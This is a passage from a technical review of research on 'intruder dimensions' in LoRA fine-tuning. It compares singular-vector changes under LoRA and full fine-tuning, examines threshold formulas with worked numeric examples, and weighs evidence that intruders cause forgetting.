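| OLMoE-1B-7B | LoRA, r = 256 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, r = 256 | 8–17% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | LoRA, r = 16 and 256 | 1–4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | LoRA, r = 256 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full fine-tuning | 0.0% |

The results for full fine-tuning agree with the earlier ones. But with LoRA, some models have intruders in almost every matrix and others have none, even though the training recipe was much the same. LoRA therefore often produces intruders, but not always. Intruders also don't depend on attention, because they appear in Mamba, which has no attention modules.

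### Counting weak singular vectors as well

Counting only the top ten vectors could miss changes in lower-ranked ones, so Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed ε at 0.5 and increased k until it covered every singular vector in the matrix. LoRA usually had more intruders than full fine-tuning at any k. On some RoBERTa tasks, full fine-tuning had more than rank-1 LoRA, but only once k reached the weakest fifth of the vectors.

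The exception was the Llama-2-7B model tuned on code instructions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders among all the singular vectors, full fine-tuning and LoRA had very similar numbers, distributed in similar ways. The methods differed clearly in the top ten singular vectors, where the fully tuned model had some intruders at higher values of ε, but far fewer than the LoRA models.

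Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to the difference between code and ordinary text, which would require full fine-tuning to change the weights more. The learning rate is another possible reason, because the fully tuned code model was trained at five times the rate of the fully tuned mathematics model. Training on both subjects at the same rate could distinguish between the two explanations.

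Intruders among weak singular vectors are also harder to interpret. A large matrix has thousands of singular values, most of them close to their neighbours, so even a small update can mix many old vectors together. Some intruders in a full count may result from this mixing. It would affect both methods, and would affect full fine-tuning more if its updates are spread across thousands of directions.

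### Training length, data and scaling

Shuttleworth and colleagues followed individual singular vectors through a LoRA run and found that an intruder's direction kept changing and its singular value grew as training continued. A count at k = 10 will therefore miss an intruder early in training, when its singular value is still too small to rank in the top ten.

They also trained RoBERTa-base on subsets of MultiNLI of different sizes. At rank 8, more data produced more intruders. At rank 1, the number settled at about the same level regardless of dataset size, perhaps because a rank-1 update is so limited. Training on a larger subset for the same number of epochs takes more steps, so the rank-8 result could come from longer training as much as from additional data.

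The number of intruders hardly changed when Shuttleworth and colleagues repeated the MultiNLI training with five random seeds. *VeFA* also reports intruders in LoRA-tuned RoBERTa-Large on all the language tasks it tested. Three of the tasks had more intruders than the others, which *VeFA* attributes to starting those runs from a model already tuned on MultiNLI.

The number of intruders depended heavily on the scaling factor α. Hu and colleagues had used α = 8 for RoBERTa-base, so Shuttleworth and colleagues repeated their own experiments with that value at every rank. Even the high-rank models then had many intruders, including the rank-64 models, which had few or none with α = 2r.

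Fixing α also reduced the effective rank of the updates, as noted earlier. At rank 768 on MultiNLI it was consistently below 50, compared with above 400 for full fine-tuning, and some high-rank runs had no higher an effective rank than runs at rank 8 or 16. (One appendix puts rank-768 LoRA with α = 2r above 768 instead of above 100. That can't be right, because no matrix that the team tuned in RoBERTa-base has more than 768 singular values.)

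Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that high-rank LoRA with a fixed α converges to a low-rank solution, so raising the rank doesn't ensure that training will use all of it.

The effect of rank alone is less clear. In the RoBERTa runs with α = 2r, Shuttleworth and colleagues held the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024, so the learning rate fell from 1.2 × 10⁻³ at rank 1 to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 64. This keeps the early changes to the merged matrix roughly equal in size, but the models with few intruders therefore had both a higher rank and a much lower learning rate. In a separate test at rank 8, the same team found that higher learning rates produced more intruders.

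Xie and Alanwar got the opposite result for rank. Their standard recipe also sets α = 2r but uses a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at every rank. On Mistral-7B, the share of matrices with an intruder rose from 49% to 91% as the rank increased from 8 to 256. When they halved the learning rate at rank 256, the share fell to 27%. So high rank doesn't prevent intruders if the update also becomes stronger.

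The absence of intruders at rank 2048 on Llama-2-7B may have a similar explanation. On the mathematics data, Biderman and colleagues already halved the learning rate at rank 256, to 5 × 10⁻⁵, because training was unstable at higher rates. A rank-2048 run may well have needed an even lower rate. If so, the result doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

Changing the form of LoRA did not remove intruders either. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested four variants on MultiNLI, using the default settings for each:

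- AdaLoRA, which gives different ranks to different matrices
- LoRA+, which uses different learning rates for A and B
- PiSSA, which starts A and B from the top singular vectors of the pretrained matrix
- VeRA, which keeps two random matrices fixed and trains only the vectors that scale them.

All four methods produced intruder dimensions, though the variants tended to have very few at rank 64. LoRA+ produced nearly the same number as ordinary rank-1 LoRA. PiSSA produced many, which makes sense because it trains the top singular vectors directly.

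### How closely the scores matched

Differences in the weights are only surprising if the models learned the task about equally well. These are the accuracies of the RoBERTa-base models behind the main results, with α = 2r:

| Task | Full | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 87.45% | 86.77% | 86.90% | 86.98% | 87.04% | 87.39% | 87.19% |
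| SST-2 | 94.38% | 94.15% | 94.50% | 94.72% | 94.72% | 94.61% | 94.72% |
| QQP | 91.52% | 90.42% | 90.54% | 90.89% | 90.93% | 90.93% | 90.61% |
| WinoGrande | 65.82% | 62.75% | 65.51% | 63.61% | 63.46% | 64.17% | 62.12% |
| SIQA | 64.99% | 64.18% | 64.38% | 66.02% | 66.07% | 65.71% | 61.67% |
| FEVER | 68.92% | 68.70% | 68.22% | 68.27% | 69.28% | 69.24% | 68.64% |

On MultiNLI, every LoRA model scores within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning, and the rank-16 model is within 0.1. The scores are consistent with the standard validation set of 9,815 questions, which would give a standard error of about 0.5 points for the difference between two models. Scores on SST-2 and FEVER are similarly close.

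On QQP, LoRA was 0.6 to 1.1 points worse at every rank. The validation set has about 40,000 questions, so even the smallest difference is about three standard errors. With only one run per rank, differences of this size could also come from the random seed, although it would be a coincidence for all six LoRA runs to do worse.

The largest gaps are at rank 64, where LoRA scores 3.7 points lower than full fine-tuning on WinoGrande and 3.3 points lower on SIQA. Each gap is about two standard errors. Guessing gives 50% on WinoGrande, and the rank-64 model's gain over guessing was about three quarters of the fully tuned model's gain.

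This matters because rank 64 is Shuttleworth and colleagues' main example of LoRA without intruders. On these two tasks, the rank-64 model may have few intruders partly because it learned less, which would fit its very low learning rate. That can't be the whole explanation, since on MultiNLI the rank-64 model scored within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning and also had few or no intruders.

The experiments with α = 8 suggest that single runs are too noisy to settle the question. Full fine-tuning has no α, yet it scored 62.51% on WinoGrande in these experiments, 3.3 points lower than in the table above. Either the two sets of experiments differed in some other setting, or repeated runs can vary by nearly as much as the gap at rank 64. With α = 8, rank-64 LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on both tasks, with 66.14% on WinoGrande and 66.38% on SIQA, and that model did have intruders.

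The Llama models' scores matched less closely. The four Alpaca checkpoints came from separate releases, so they may differ in more than the training method. In the instruction runs by Biderman and colleagues, only rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code, while ranks 64 and 256 both came close on mathematics.

Shuttleworth and colleagues acknowledge that some of these LoRA models learned less, and present the Llama results as evidence that intruders also appear on harder tasks and in larger models. The low-rank Llama models can't be used to show that weights differ when scores are equal. The rank-256 models are better evidence, because they had intruders and scored about as well as full fine-tuning on both subjects. The RoBERTa models at ranks 1 to 16 on MultiNLI are even better evidence, because their scores were close and the number of intruders was stable across seeds.

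## Why LoRA creates intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning does not

An intruder dimension appears only when an update is strong along one direction and does more than strengthen a direction the pretrained matrix already had. LoRA and full fine-tuning start from the same W0 and can train on the same examples, so the cause must be how each method turns a gradient into a weight change. The two methods do this differently from the first training step.

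### The first training step

Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs X, with one column per token, by W to produce the outputs Y = WX. If the loss is L, the gradient for the whole matrix is

G = (∂L/∂Y)Xᵀ

B starts at zero, so the LoRA model is initially identical to the pretrained one, and both methods have the same gradient G at the first step if they are given the same examples. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, full fine-tuning changes the weight matrix by −ηG.

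For LoRA, the gradients for B and A are the ones given earlier, GAᵀ and BᵀG, times the multiplier γ = α/r. As Shuttleworth and colleagues derive in an appendix, A stays at its random starting value A₀ in this step, since B is zero, while B becomes −ηγGA₀ᵀ. The change in the merged matrix is γ times the new B times A₀:

ΔW = −ηγ²GA₀ᵀA₀

The factor A₀ᵀA₀ is a random n × n matrix of rank r. It removes any part of an input outside the span of A₀'s r rows, so LoRA's first update acts on only r random input directions, regardless of which directions matter in the data.

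In a two-dimensional example, let G have rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), let A₀ be the single row (0.6, 0.8), and let γ be 1. Full fine-tuning changes the weight matrix by −η times G, which acts on the two input axes separately. LoRA changes it by −η times the matrix with rows (1.08, 1.44) and (0.48, 0.64). This matrix has rank 1, and its input direction is the random row (0.6, 0.8), while its output direction is proportional to (1.8, 0.8).

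The derivation shows that the two methods' updates differ from the first step, but not why LoRA's update should end up strong along a new direction. A₀ randomizes the input directions, but intruders are usually counted by output directions alone. Those come from GA₀ᵀ and are mixtures of the gradient's own output directions. Full fine-tuning's first step isn't necessarily spread across many directions, because the rank of G can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch. The formulas also hold only for plain gradient descent, while most fine-tuning uses Adam, which rescales the gradient entry by entry.

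### How multiplying B by A concentrates an update

Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that LoRA creates intruder dimensions partly because it multiplies two matrices, B and A, which usually exaggerates the differences among their singular values. Suppose B and A both have singular values 4, 2 and 1, and their strong directions line up. Then BA has singular values 16, 4 and 1. The ratio of the largest to the smallest rises from 4 to 16, and the effective rank falls from 2.60 to 1.95. If the strong directions of B lined up with the weak directions of A instead, all three singular values of BA would be 4.

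Training tends to produce the first arrangement. In plain gradient descent with small steps and equal learning rates, the gradients above imply that BᵀB and AAᵀ change by the same amount at each step. Since B starts at zero,

BᵀB = AAᵀ − A₀A₀ᵀ

For r far below n, the rows of A₀ are nearly at right angles and nearly equal in length, so A₀A₀ᵀ is close to a constant c times the identity matrix. B and A are therefore strongest along the same inner directions, and a singular value b of B becomes b√(b² + c) in the product. With c = 1, singular values of 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.204 and 0.1005, which leaves their ratio almost unchanged. Singular values of 4 and 2 become 16.5 and 4.5, and the ratio nearly doubles. The exaggeration is thus weak early in training and grows as the learned part of A outgrows its random start. (Adam breaks the exact equality, so this describes a tendency.)

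To test the idea, Shuttleworth and colleagues set A to a random matrix whose singular values all equal 1, froze it, and trained only B. BA then has the same singular values as B, so multiplying by A can't amplify the differences between them. They kept the rest of the RoBERTa recipe and found far fewer high-ranking intruder dimensions than with ordinary LoRA. They consider the comparison fair because earlier work had found that training B matters more than training A, and that training B alone approximates LoRA well.

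The result also suggests that the random projection isn't the main cause. With A frozen, every update passes through the same r random input directions, whereas ordinary LoRA can turn A towards more useful ones. If the projection alone produced intruders, freezing A should have kept their number high. But the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the product, because freezing A also removes many of the trained parameters and one of the two ways the update can grow. A weaker update might therefore explain some of the drop.

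### A concentrated update and a diffuse one of the same size

Suppose we add a rank-one update of strength 12, with random input and output directions, to a 4096 × 4096 pretrained matrix. The matrix has ten singular values of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and the other 4,086 are close to zero. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to each of the ten old singular vectors, so the update barely interacts with them. The new matrix has singular values of about 12, 10, 9 and so on. Its top singular vector is nearly the update's direction and typically has a cosine below 0.1 with even the closest old vector, which makes it an intruder dimension by any reasonable threshold.

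If the same Frobenius norm, 12, is instead spread over the whole matrix as independent random noise, each of the 16.8 million entries has a standard deviation of 12/4096, or about 0.003. The largest singular value is then about 2 × √4096 times that standard deviation, or 0.375, which is 32 times smaller than that of the rank-one update.

The noise barely changes the ten old vectors. If the noise has largest singular value 0.375, the cosine between an old vector with singular value σ and its new version is about √(1 − (0.1875/σ)²), which is 0.98 for σ = 1 and above 0.999 for σ = 10. The singular values also barely change, with the smallest of the ten rising from 1 to about 1.035. All ten vectors keep their positions when ordered by singular value, even though the update has full rank and the same norm as the one that produced an intruder.

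LoRA's possible updates lie between these extremes. If the update consists of 64 random directions of equal strength, each has strength 12/√64 = 1.5. The nine strongest old vectors still rank highest, and an intruder ranks tenth. With 256 directions, each has strength 0.75 and none reaches the top ten. Increasing the LoRA rank keeps intruders out of the top ten here only because the update's norm stays the same and is spread evenly across the directions.

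Shuttleworth and colleagues give a similar example, in which they add a random rank-one matrix stronger than the pretrained matrix's largest singular value. That is enough to create an intruder dimension here, but a weaker update can also create one. For example, an update of strength 5.5 would rank sixth in the spectrum and still be an intruder in the top ten.

### The strength at which an intruder appears

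Xie and Alanwar try to calculate the necessary strength for each weight matrix from its pretrained singular values. They multiply the trained update by an adjustable factor s, so the matrix becomes W0 + sγBA. At s = 0 the model is the pretrained one, and at s = 1 it is the LoRA model as trained. Their prediction for the strength at which an intruder first appears is

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, so γσ₁(BA) is the strength of the trained update along its strongest direction. The intruder threshold θ̄ is the strength a randomly placed rank-one update needs to stand out from the pretrained spectrum. If s* is below 1, the formula predicts that the model as trained has an intruder dimension in that matrix.

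The theory behind θ̄ comes from *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011), which proves what happens when a few strong directions are added to a large random matrix. The largest singular value stays the same until an added direction exceeds a critical strength. A new singular value then separates from the rest, and its singular vector points partly along the added direction. For a square matrix of independent random entries whose largest singular value is 2, the critical strength is 1. An added direction can therefore stand out when it is just over half as strong as the matrix's own strongest direction, because the many directions that are nearly as strong as that one combine with it. At strength 2, the new singular value is 2.5, and its vector has a cosine of 0.87 with the added direction.

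For a square p × p matrix with singular values σ₁, …, σₚ, the calculation uses the function

φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

A random rank-one update of strength θ produces a new singular value at the point z above σ₁ where φ(z) = 1/θ. The exact equation contains the cosines between the update and every pretrained singular vector. Xie and Alanwar obtain the simpler one by assuming that each squared cosine equals its average for a random direction, 1/p, and that terms with random signs cancel. Since φ falls as z moves away from the spectrum, a weak update needs a point very close to σ₁, and θ̄ is 1/φ(z₀) at a point z₀ just above it. (For an m × n matrix, let p be the smaller dimension and c the smaller divided by the larger. Then θ̄ = D(z₀)^(−1/2), where D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z].)

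In the example matrix, setting z₀ to 10.1, which is 1% above the largest singular value, gives φ(z₀) = 0.1004 and θ̄ = 9.96. Suppose a rank-one adapter has α = 2, so γ = 2, and σ₁(BA) = 6. Its strength is 2 × 6 = 12, and s* = 9.96/12 = 0.83, so the intruder should appear once the update reaches 83% of its trained strength. If a lower learning rate had left σ₁(BA) at 3, s* would be 1.66, and the formula would predict no intruder because s* is above 1.

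φ is infinite at σ₁, so z₀ has to sit above it, and how far above is a choice. Xie and Alanwar varied the distance from 0.01% to 3% of σ₁. Over that range, θ̄ for the typical matrix changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their seven base models and by 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two. For the example matrix, θ̄ rose from 4.5 to 10.2. They accept this variation because θ̄ levels off at the upper end of the range and the change stays within the factor of 10 they had set as the limit. The variation is still large for a prediction that counts as successful when it is within a factor of two.

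### Predictions for trained adapters

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters on seven base models and tested the formula on 9,840 weight matrices. For each matrix, they tried 25 values of s spanning a factor of 100 and recorded the first at which an intruder appeared. They decided in advance that the formula would pass if at least 70% of its predictions were within a factor of two of the measured value and the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was at least 0.6. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the formula put the matrices in exactly the right order.

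The formula was within a factor of two for 82.2% of matrices (95% confidence interval 78.5% to 86.2%). The rank correlation was 0.66, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.74 that extends slightly below the pass mark. Both figures are averages over adapters, so OLMoE doesn't dominate them, even though it contains nearly two thirds of the matrices and the formula did unusually well on it. Each OLMoE layer has 64 small expert modules.

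The predictions also distinguished matrices that had an intruder at s = 1 from those that didn't, with a mean AUC of 0.89 over the 14 adapters that contained both kinds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen matrix with an intruder has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing would score 0.5. On six adapters trained and published by other people, 81% of predictions were within a factor of two.

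Ordinary LoRA training brings some base models much closer to the threshold than others. For the rank-256 Mistral-7B adapter, the median measured threshold was s = 0.65, so a typical matrix acquired an intruder well before the update reached its trained strength. The median was 1.74 for a rank-256 Llama adapter and 4.78 for a rank-16 OLMo-2 adapter. This fits the earlier finding that, at rank 256, 91% of Mistral's matrices had intruders and none of OLMo-2's did.

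The learning rate can move one model across nearly the whole range. These are rank-256 adapters for Mistral-7B, all trained on mathematics:

| Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 27% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 93% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |

The pretrained spectrum, and therefore θ̄, is the same in every row, and only the strength of the trained update changes. Update strength also explains why higher ranks produced more intruders in Mistral at a fixed learning rate. As the rank rose from 8 to 256, the strongest direction of the update grew from 0.72 to 1.14 times the median threshold. Increasing the scaling multiplier has a similar effect. The rsLoRA variant does this by dividing α by √r instead of r, and at rank 64 it raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B matrices with an intruder from 1% to 66%.

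Real intruders usually appeared at a lower update strength than the formula predicted, by a typical factor of 1.2 on Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 on Llama and OLMo-2. The theorem assumes that the update's directions are unrelated to the pretrained matrix, which isn't true of an update trained by gradients. A LoRA update also has several strong directions, and any of them can cross the threshold first. When Xie and Alanwar used the measured cosines of the top direction instead of random ones, the typical ratio of measured to predicted strength rose from 0.80 to 0.90. When they also evaluated every direction of the update, it rose to 0.95.

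### Separating concentration from direction

Trained adapters vary in strength, spread and direction at the same time. To separate these factors, Xie and Alanwar built five kinds of artificial update for about 24 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B. Every update had Frobenius norm 2θ̄, so a rank-one update in a random direction should cross the threshold at s = 0.5.

| Artificial update | Result |
|---|---|
| One random direction | Intruders in every matrix, at a median s of 0.500 |
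| Sixteen random directions | Intruders at about three times that strength |
| One direction, aligned with the top pretrained vectors | No intruders at any strength |
| Several directions, aligned with the top pretrained vectors | No intruders at any strength |
| One direction, aligned with weaker pretrained vectors | A new top singular value at s of about 0.5, but never an intruder |

The first two rows differ only in concentration. With sixteen equal directions, each has a quarter of the strength, so a simple calculation predicts that they will cross the threshold four times later. The first crossing came somewhat earlier than predicted because only one of the sixteen has to cross.

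The last row shows that a strong update doesn't always create an intruder dimension. If an update of strength 12 lies exactly along the weakest of the ten singular vectors in the example matrix, that vector's singular value rises from 1 to 13. The vector moves to the top of the spectrum, but it was already a singular vector of the pretrained matrix. An intruder appears only when the update is strong enough and its direction doesn't match an existing singular vector.

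These updates are artificial and the test covers few matrices from one model, so the results don't show how often training produces each kind of update. Sixteen directions is also few compared with the hundreds that full fine-tuning uses.

### How far full fine-tuning is from the threshold

Xie and Alanwar also applied the threshold θ̄ to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models that they had fully fine-tuned on the same data as the LoRA models. In each matrix, they removed the part of the update that lay along the top pretrained directions and measured the strength of the strongest remaining direction. It was below θ̄ in all 420 matrices, with a median of 0.005θ̄ for Qwen and 0.008θ̄ for Llama. The few intruders in the fully tuned Qwen model must therefore have another cause, such as the mixing of old vectors.

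Full fine-tuning spreads its updates over hundreds of directions. One proposed explanation for the difference between the methods is that LoRA concentrates comparable energy (squared Frobenius norm) in at most r directions, where r is the adapter's rank.

Spread alone can't account for a gap this large. In an update with the participation ratio measured for Qwen, about 385, the top direction must have a strength of at least 1/√385, or about a twentieth, of the update's Frobenius norm. A LoRA update of the same norm could therefore be at most 20 times stronger along its top direction. But one rank-16 Qwen adapter had a median measured threshold of s = 3.80, so its trained strength was about a quarter of the threshold, roughly 50 times the fraction for full fine-tuning. Either the full fine-tuning updates were smaller overall, or their strongest parts lay along the top pretrained directions,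 which the measurement leaves out. The artificial updates suggest that changes along those directions wouldn't create intruders anyway. Comparing the norms of the two methods' updates, and how much of each lies along pretrained directions, would show which factor matters more.

The evidence suggests that intruder dimensions appear when fine-tuning makes a strong enough change along a new direction, so LoRA's low rank is only part of the explanation. Full fine-tuning never makes such a change, partly because its updates are spread out. LoRA often does, but a low enough learning rate prevents it, even in a model as easily affected as Mistral.

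### What the threshold formula adds

*The Intruder Threshold* is an unreviewed preprint from July 2026, and some of its claims are stronger than its results. Xie and Alanwar call their validation "pre-registered", but they fixed the pass marks only in their own analysis code, not in a public registry. They trained nearly all their own adapters with a single recipe and ran each configuration once, apart from a few repeated seeds.

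The 82.2% figure is less impressive because a constant does just as well. Xie and Alanwar report that if every matrix in an adapter is assigned the median of that adapter's measured thresholds, 83% of predictions are within a factor of two, because the thresholds within an adapter are close together. The constant can't replace the formula, since finding it requires the measurements it is supposed to predict, and it can't be used to identify which matrices are most at risk. The formula's value therefore depends on how well it ranks the matrices and on whether it gets the overall scale right without those measurements.

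An older, simpler rule is slightly better at ranking than the primary version of the formula, with a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.66, although fewer of its predictions (71%) are within a factor of two. This rule is the condition in the example from Shuttleworth and colleagues, which amounts to using the largest pretrained singular value, σ₁, in place of θ̄.

The primary version overestimates the strength needed to create an intruder when a matrix has a few isolated large singular values. In the example matrix, θ̄ is 9.96 because it is the strength at which a new direction would rise above the whole spectrum. But the intruder count covers the top ten vectors, so a new direction can count as an intruder at a strength only a little above 1. In OLMo-2's attention output matrices, the largest singular value is 3.7 times the top of the main group, and intruders typically appear at about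 a third of the predicted strength. A second version, which first discards the isolated values, raises the average rank correlation to 0.90 but tends to predict intruders at too low a strength.

The geometric mean of the two versions is within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. This figure alone is weak evidence, because Xie and Alanwar specified both versions in advance but decided to combine them only after seeing results from their own adapters. They then tested the combination on the six published adapters, which had not influenced that decision. It was within a factor of two for 99.7% of matrices, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is the best evidence that the formula captures something σ₁ alone doesn't, though it comes from only six adapters.

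The formula also can't fully predict intruders before training. θ̄ can be computed from the pretrained weights alone, but s* also contains σ₁(BA), which depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of steps. When Xie and Alanwar used the threshold to set limits on an adapter's strength, they needed a calibration constant from an earlier run.

### Other theories

In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain new directions using the column span of the pretrained matrix W0, the set of all outputs it can produce. LoRA adds BA to W0 and can in principle produce outputs outside that set. Their method, GAIN, only rescales the rows or columns of W0, and rescaling columns leaves the set unchanged. After training on eight subjects in turn, the space spanned by the top ten singular vectors overlapped with the original by 0.53 for LoRA and 0.91 for a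 version of GAIN.

This account can't explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, as Xie and Alanwar point out, because both methods add an unrestricted matrix to W0. Column span is also too coarse a measure, because a square matrix of full rank can already produce every output. No update can leave its span, yet such matrices often acquire intruders. Yao and colleagues also claim that rescaling rows leaves the singular vectors unchanged, which isn't true in general. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has its top input singular vector at 45 degrees, and doubling the first row turns that vector to about 26 degrees. Their measured overlap of 0.91 also shows that the vectors moved, since unchanged vectors would give 1.

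*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a single attention layer simple enough to solve exactly. The layer first learns one task from plentiful artificial data, then adapts to a second task through a rank-one update. The correct solution to the second task differs from that of the first by a rank-one matrix in a random direction, so the update should learn a new direction. The theory predicts the error on new examples and the cosine between the learned direction and the correct one. In some conditions the error is low even though the cosine is poor, so here too a good score doesn't show what the model learned. The second stage uses only LoRA, so the theory doesn't compare it with full fine-tuning.

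*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2026) models the tokens in a transformer as particles that move from layer to layer and gather into clusters. A LoRA update changes their paths. The theory has two transitions beyond which the clusters move away from their original positions, one as the update grows and one as the network gets deeper. Both concern the model's internal representations, not the singular vectors of its weights. For random updates, the predicted movement depends only on the sum of the squared strengths of the update's directions. The prediction therefore doesn't distinguish one strong direction from many weak ones with the same sum, although the intruder threshold depends on that difference.

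Koubbi and colleagues found that trained LoRA updates to a small Qwen model overlap with the top pretrained input direction of the value matrices more than random updates would. At ranks 8 and 32, the overlap grew during training. An update can respond to a pretrained input direction and still produce a new output direction, so this finding does not necessarily conflict with the idea that LoRA introduces new directions.

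Such an update needs more strength to create an intruder. In the example matrix, suppose an update of strength 12 maps the top pretrained input direction to a random output direction. The matrix already maps that input to its old output with strength 10, so the combined output has strength 15.6 and a cosine of 0.64 with the old one. The cosine falls below 0.5 only if the update's strength exceeds 17.3. Yet trained adapters typically need less strength than random ones. Xie and Alanwar argue that the two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Koubbi and colleagues report overlap relative to chance. Eight random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space capture on average less than 1% of any given vector's squared length, so an update can overlap with the top pretrained direction several times more than chance and still miss most of it.

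## Whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting

A new direction in a weight matrix is harmful only if it damages abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues argue that intruder dimensions do this, based on a correlation and on experiments that change the intruders directly. The experiments are good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models. But fully fine-tuned models have almost no intruders and usually forget more than LoRA models after training on one task, so intruders can't be the only cause.

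### The correlation with forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI with rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates to vary the number of intruders. They counted the intruders after each epoch and measured the pseudo-loss on pretraining text. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the pseudo-loss was 0.971 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for the Llama-2-7B models tuned on code and mathematics instructions. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the target task for either RoBERTa (−0.34) or Llama (−0.32).

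The reported p-values imply about 15 measurements for RoBERTa and 30 for Llama. Many of these come from the same run at successive epochs, so they aren't independent, and the correlations are less certain than their p-values suggest.

A bigger problem is that the learning rate affects both the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting. A higher rate strengthens LoRA's update, which produces more intruders, but it also changes the model in other ways that could cause forgetting. Longer training has the same two effects. Intruders and forgetting could therefore increase together even if intruders didn't cause forgetting. Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates increased forgetting in experiments that didn't use LoRA.

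The sweep showed that LoRA doesn't always forget less than full fine-tuning. At high learning rates, the rank-8 models had many intruders and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model, although all the LoRA models had similar accuracy after five epochs. Fixing α at 8 instead of 2r increased both intruders and forgetting at high ranks, with about the same accuracy on the target task. That change also lowered the effective rank of the updates, so it doesn't isolate the intruders' effect either.

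### Scaling intruders down

The more direct test changes the intruders in a finished model. In each matrix that had any, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the intruder with the largest singular value σ. If its output vector is u and its input vector is v, the modified matrix is

W = W0 + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The tuned matrix W0 + ΔW already contains the term σuvᵀ, so adding (λ − 1)σuvᵀ changes the intruder's strength from σ to λσ and leaves the other singular values and vectors unchanged. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. Setting λ to 0.7 reduces an intruder's strength from 12 to 8.4.

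Forgetting in these results is how much fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss. For example, if fine-tuning raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.3, reducing forgetting by a third would lower it to 2.2. Accuracy changes are also relative to the unmodified LoRA model.

| Model and task | Rank | λ | Change in forgetting | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.7 | −33.2% | 0.0% |
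| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.1 | −52.0% | −3.3% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 1 | 0.1 | −13.3% | −18.7% |
| Llama, MetaMathQA | 256 | 0.5 | −25.2% | +1.8% |
| Llama, MetaMathQA | 256 | 0.3 | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| Llama, MetaMathQA | 16 | 0.7 | −28.2% | −2.7% |
| Llama, MetaMathQA | 16 | 0.3 | −46.5% | −15.0% |
| Llama, code instructions | 16 | 0.3 | −37.5% | −1.6% |
| Llama, code instructions | 256 | 0.3 | −12.8% | −4.3% |

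In the best cases, forgetting fell by a third with almost no loss of accuracy. But reducing the intruders in the rank-16 mathematics model to 30% of their strength cut its accuracy by 15%, or about 0.09 on a score near 0.58. Shuttleworth and colleagues write that halving the intruders' strength in RoBERTa always reduced accuracy by less than 2%, but their table shows a 2.7% loss for MultiNLI at rank 1.

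Large reductions are especially harmful at low rank. A rank-1 update has only one direction, so an intruder contains nearly everything the adapter learned in that matrix. Small reductions were much safer. At λ = 0.9, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2%, and forgetting fell by 1.4% to 14.6%.

A large reduction can also remove part of the pretrained model. In the earlier random-matrix example, an update of strength 2 created a singular value of 2.5, and the new singular vectors had a cosine of 0.87 with the update's directions. The update therefore contributes 2 × 0.87² ≈ 1.5 to the new singular value, and the pretrained matrix contributes the other 1.0. In this example, any λ below 0.4 would remove some of the pretrained matrix's contribution. Something similar may have happened in the rank-1 RoBERTa models, where lowering λ from 0.3 to 0.1 slightly increased forgetting on all three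 tasks.

As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled neighbouring singular vectors that the model had kept from pretraining and that had similar singular values. Weakening these vectors sharply increased forgetting and reduced task accuracy more than weakening the intruders did, so the improvement doesn't come from weakening just any strong direction. When the team made the intruders 50% stronger, forgetting increased and task accuracy stayed roughly flat.

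This control doesn't show that intruders are worse than other parts of the update. Weakening a neighbouring vector damages the pretrained model because most of that vector's strength comes from W0. Much of an intruder's strength comes from ΔW, so weakening it partly undoes the fine-tuning, and partly undoing any update might reduce forgetting. A stricter control would shrink the rest of ΔW by the same Frobenius norm and compare the effects on forgetting and accuracy. At rank 1, there is almost nothing in the rest of ΔW to shrink, so weakening the intruder is close to weakening the whole update.

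### Training on six tasks in sequence

If intruders cause forgetting, a model that collects more of them should forget more. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI, QQP, SST-2, SIQA, WinoGrande and FEVER, in that order. After each task, they merged the LoRA update into the weights and started a new adapter. They then tested the model on all six tasks, first retraining the small output layer for each, so that the scores reflected what the rest of the network had retained.

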